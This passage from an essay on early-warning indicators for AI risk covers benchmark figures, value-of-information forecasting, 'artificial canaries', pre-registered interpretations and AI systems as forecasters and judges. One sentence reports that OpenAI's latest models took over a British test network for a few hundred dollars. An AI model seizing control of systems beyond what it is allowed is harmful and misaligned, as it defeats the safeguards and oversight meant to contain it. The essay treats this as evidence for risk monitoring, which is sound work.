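No indicator does well in all three columns, and those with the longest lead times tend to have the weakest link to harm. It makes sense to let early indicators trigger minor responses and to require later ones for disruptive responses. A score far above a recorded forecast could trigger an attempt to reproduce it independently. If the score holds up, the developer could tighten its filters while somebody runs an uplift trial. Keeping a model off the market for a year would normally require a worrying trial result or a rise in actual incidents, unless the possible loss were so large that waiting for either would be reckless.

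A developer's own figures can change quickly. Fortune (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra to track the model's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up. Within about three hours, the rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. The older model's rate went from about three times the new model's to almost five times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. That may be true, but the revised figures would have triggered a warning set at a fourfold improvement, and the original figures would not have.

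Costs, too, are meaningful only together with the set-up that produced them. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard software around it, which let it keep notes. With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. OpenAI's latest models took over the British test network for only a few hundred dollars, which suggests that price would stop few attackers if the safeguards failed.

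Choosing the measure can matter even more than running the test well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI designs machine learning experiments, which could give outsiders a substitute for companies' private data on research speed. On eight research problems, the model under test planned experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI did all the programming. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the model with the best human attempt on each problem.

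The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the best experts to reach the same score, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. On this measure, leading models had doubled their advantage every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores without accounting for computing, they found no acceleration, as scores relative to the experts had doubled about every 15 months throughout.

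Both trends come from the same experiments. A model can learn to reach an expert's result much sooner without getting much further by the end. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion could cite the first trend and a sceptic could cite the second, so an official should decide which trend matters before seeing the data. The efficiency measure is probably more relevant to how fast a company can improve its models with limited computing power. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, and research that takes months to check may not speed up as much.

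### Asking which events would change minds

The table compares indicators that people already use, and the Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for finding new ones. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and catastrophic risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a revised probability at the end of each branch.

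The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions and asked eight superforecasters to evaluate them. They scored each question by its value of information, or how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question scores well if the event it describes is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind.

One superforecaster's answers show how this works. The question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing a substantial number of people from voting, moving freely, using their money or going online. This forecaster put the chance at only 0.5%, but would then raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The measure of a change from an old probability *p* to a new probability *q* is

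*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The calculation then has four steps:

1. If the event happens, the estimate goes from 0.1% to 10%, and *D* is 0.367.
2. If it doesn't happen, the estimate must fall to (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%, and *D* is 0.00015.
3. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198.
4. A question that settled the matter completely would score 0.001 × ln(1/0.001) + 0.999 × ln(1/0.999) = 0.00791.

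The question therefore has 25% (0.00198/0.00791) of the maximum possible value for this forecaster. A question about an event that has a 40% chance of happening and would raise the risk only from 0.1% to 0.15% would score about 1%.

Few questions came close to 25% of the maximum value. This one averaged 3.6% across the superforecasters, mostly because of that one person, but it still ranked first among the questions for 2030, both for them and for a separate group of concerned specialists. On average, questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. For example, a long-running bet about whether a computer will pass the Turing test scored only 0.27%.

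Value of information does not measure whether there is still time to act, which limits its use in designing a warning system. The superforecasters' most informative question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050, followed by a response that experts considered ineffective. Such an event would change minds, but it would itself be a catastrophe. An official would have to combine value of information with *e* in the decision rule, which would favour less dramatic events that come earlier.

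It is also unclear whether people would change their minds as they predicted. Between the main survey in 2023 and a follow-up in 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 1% to 4.2% and another's from 0.1% to 0.4%, either because of outside events or because they had thought about it more. The sample was tiny, and McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between individual questions. They may also have discarded better questions early on, since specialists gave the second-highest score for 2030 to a question that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of their first ranking.

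### Artificial canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed looking for AI abilities that could serve as early warnings, as canaries once warned miners of bad air. Experts list the milestones on the way to some important event, then draw arrows from each milestone to those it would make easier. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that lies on the only route to something important.

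Cremer and Whittlestone's first illustration is election manipulation. Researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. They might say that targets stop talking when they realise they are talking to a bot, in which case progress in language processing would be a warning sign. Cremer and Whittlestone assumed this bottleneck only for the example, but it has since been partly tested. Chatbots now write fluently, yet the influence operations that OpenAI stopped in 2024 reached few people. Lack of fluency was apparently not the only obstacle, so progress in language processing would have been a poor sign of harm, though a good sign of capability.

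The second illustration draws on interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at economically useful tasks. The researchers drew the map themselves and found three candidate milestones: forming abstract representations whose parts can be recombined, storing and updating knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things that cannot be observed directly. The first was supposed to unlock mathematical reasoning, among other abilities. AI now proves major theorems, but it would be hard to say when it acquired the underlying ability, because the candidates are general descriptions, not tests. An official can't tie a response to a milestone unless people can agree that AI has reached it.

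Cremer and Whittlestone argue for a low threshold, since spending slightly too much on monitoring is better than missing a major change. The decision rule supports this as long as the response is only monitoring. They also admit that a map of bottlenecks might help developers remove them, and that a canary may give little warning if rapid progress follows it. The most useful part of their proposal may be asking specialists about obstacles they deal with every day, because they can answer from what they already know instead of predicting the future.

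### Writing down what a result would mean

People can record in advance how they would interpret any indicator. A useful record includes the test and its set-up, the score that would count, the deadline, the harm, its probability before and after the result, and the response. An expert surprised by the result then can't change the standard without others noticing.

Participants in METR's pilot survey, described earlier, disagreed about how much it would mean if a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers. Specialists thought this would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The panel's conclusion would be a poor trigger for a joint response because some of the people who had to act on it would not accept it.

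The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed would raise its median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI gave novices a fivefold advantage. Such a result would change decisions only about measures whose threshold, *C*/(*eL*), lies between those two figures. Measures with a lower threshold are already worth taking, and the result would not be enough to justify those with a higher one. Before paying for a trial, an official should check that at least one available response has a threshold in the range that the trial could affect.

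A written record also makes it possible to check whether someone's answers fit together. The average of a person's estimates after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, should equal their estimate now. For example, an expert who puts the risk at 0.3% and gives the alarming trial result a 10% chance must expect to end up at about 0.26% otherwise, because

0.10 × 0.7% + 0.90 × 0.26% = 0.3%.

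An expert who would raise their estimate after any alarming result but never lower it after a reassuring one is breaking this rule, and should have raised the estimate already. For each possible trial result that Parry and colleagues' panel considered, the median estimate was at or above the starting point. Group medians don't have to follow the rule, so this doesn't prove that any member was inconsistent, but it would be a good reason to ask each member about their own estimates.

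### AI systems as judges

Collecting all these forecasts from people is slow and expensive, since a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. AI may soon do much of this work. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reported in November that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

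Choosing indicators mostly requires conditional forecasts, and the evidence that AI can make these well is weaker. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters, and a better test was a few months away.

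Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell an official how much one AI skill matters, because, as with the virology milestone, the forecast also reflects AI's other improvements. Isolating the effect of one skill means holding the other factors fixed, and ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, more than any human panel would forecast, though AI could forecast them all. To test whether such AI forecasts are accurate, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

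Like human forecasters, AI forecasters tend to underestimate AI. According to Alexander, in the summer the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026, shortly before it solved one. If officials treated every result that beat an AI forecast as a warning, they would get far too many. They would first have to measure how far the forecasts usually fall short, then flag only results that beat them by more than that.

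AI models have done poorly at judging the importance of research, which is closer to judging what an AI result means for risk. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had also compared. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

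The human figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by having them talk in pairs and keeping only the judgements they felt strongly about. Also dropping pairs of proposals with similar scores raised it to 77%. Some of the early disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, which is easy to fix. A short discussion before a panel gives its verdict on an AI result would probably remove some of the same errors, but the panel members would no longer be judging the result independently.

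TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model loses points for disagreeing with them even when it is right. TasteVal based its scores on experimental outcomes, and the best model beat the experts. This suggests that AI judges better when it can test its ideas quickly and learn from the results. It can't do this when judging whether a new model makes an epidemic more likely.

An official could still use AI to produce dated forecasts and look for flaws in a claim. But the opinions of several AI judges may not be independent, because the models learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. A model from the company that announced the result is an especially poor choice for the second test.
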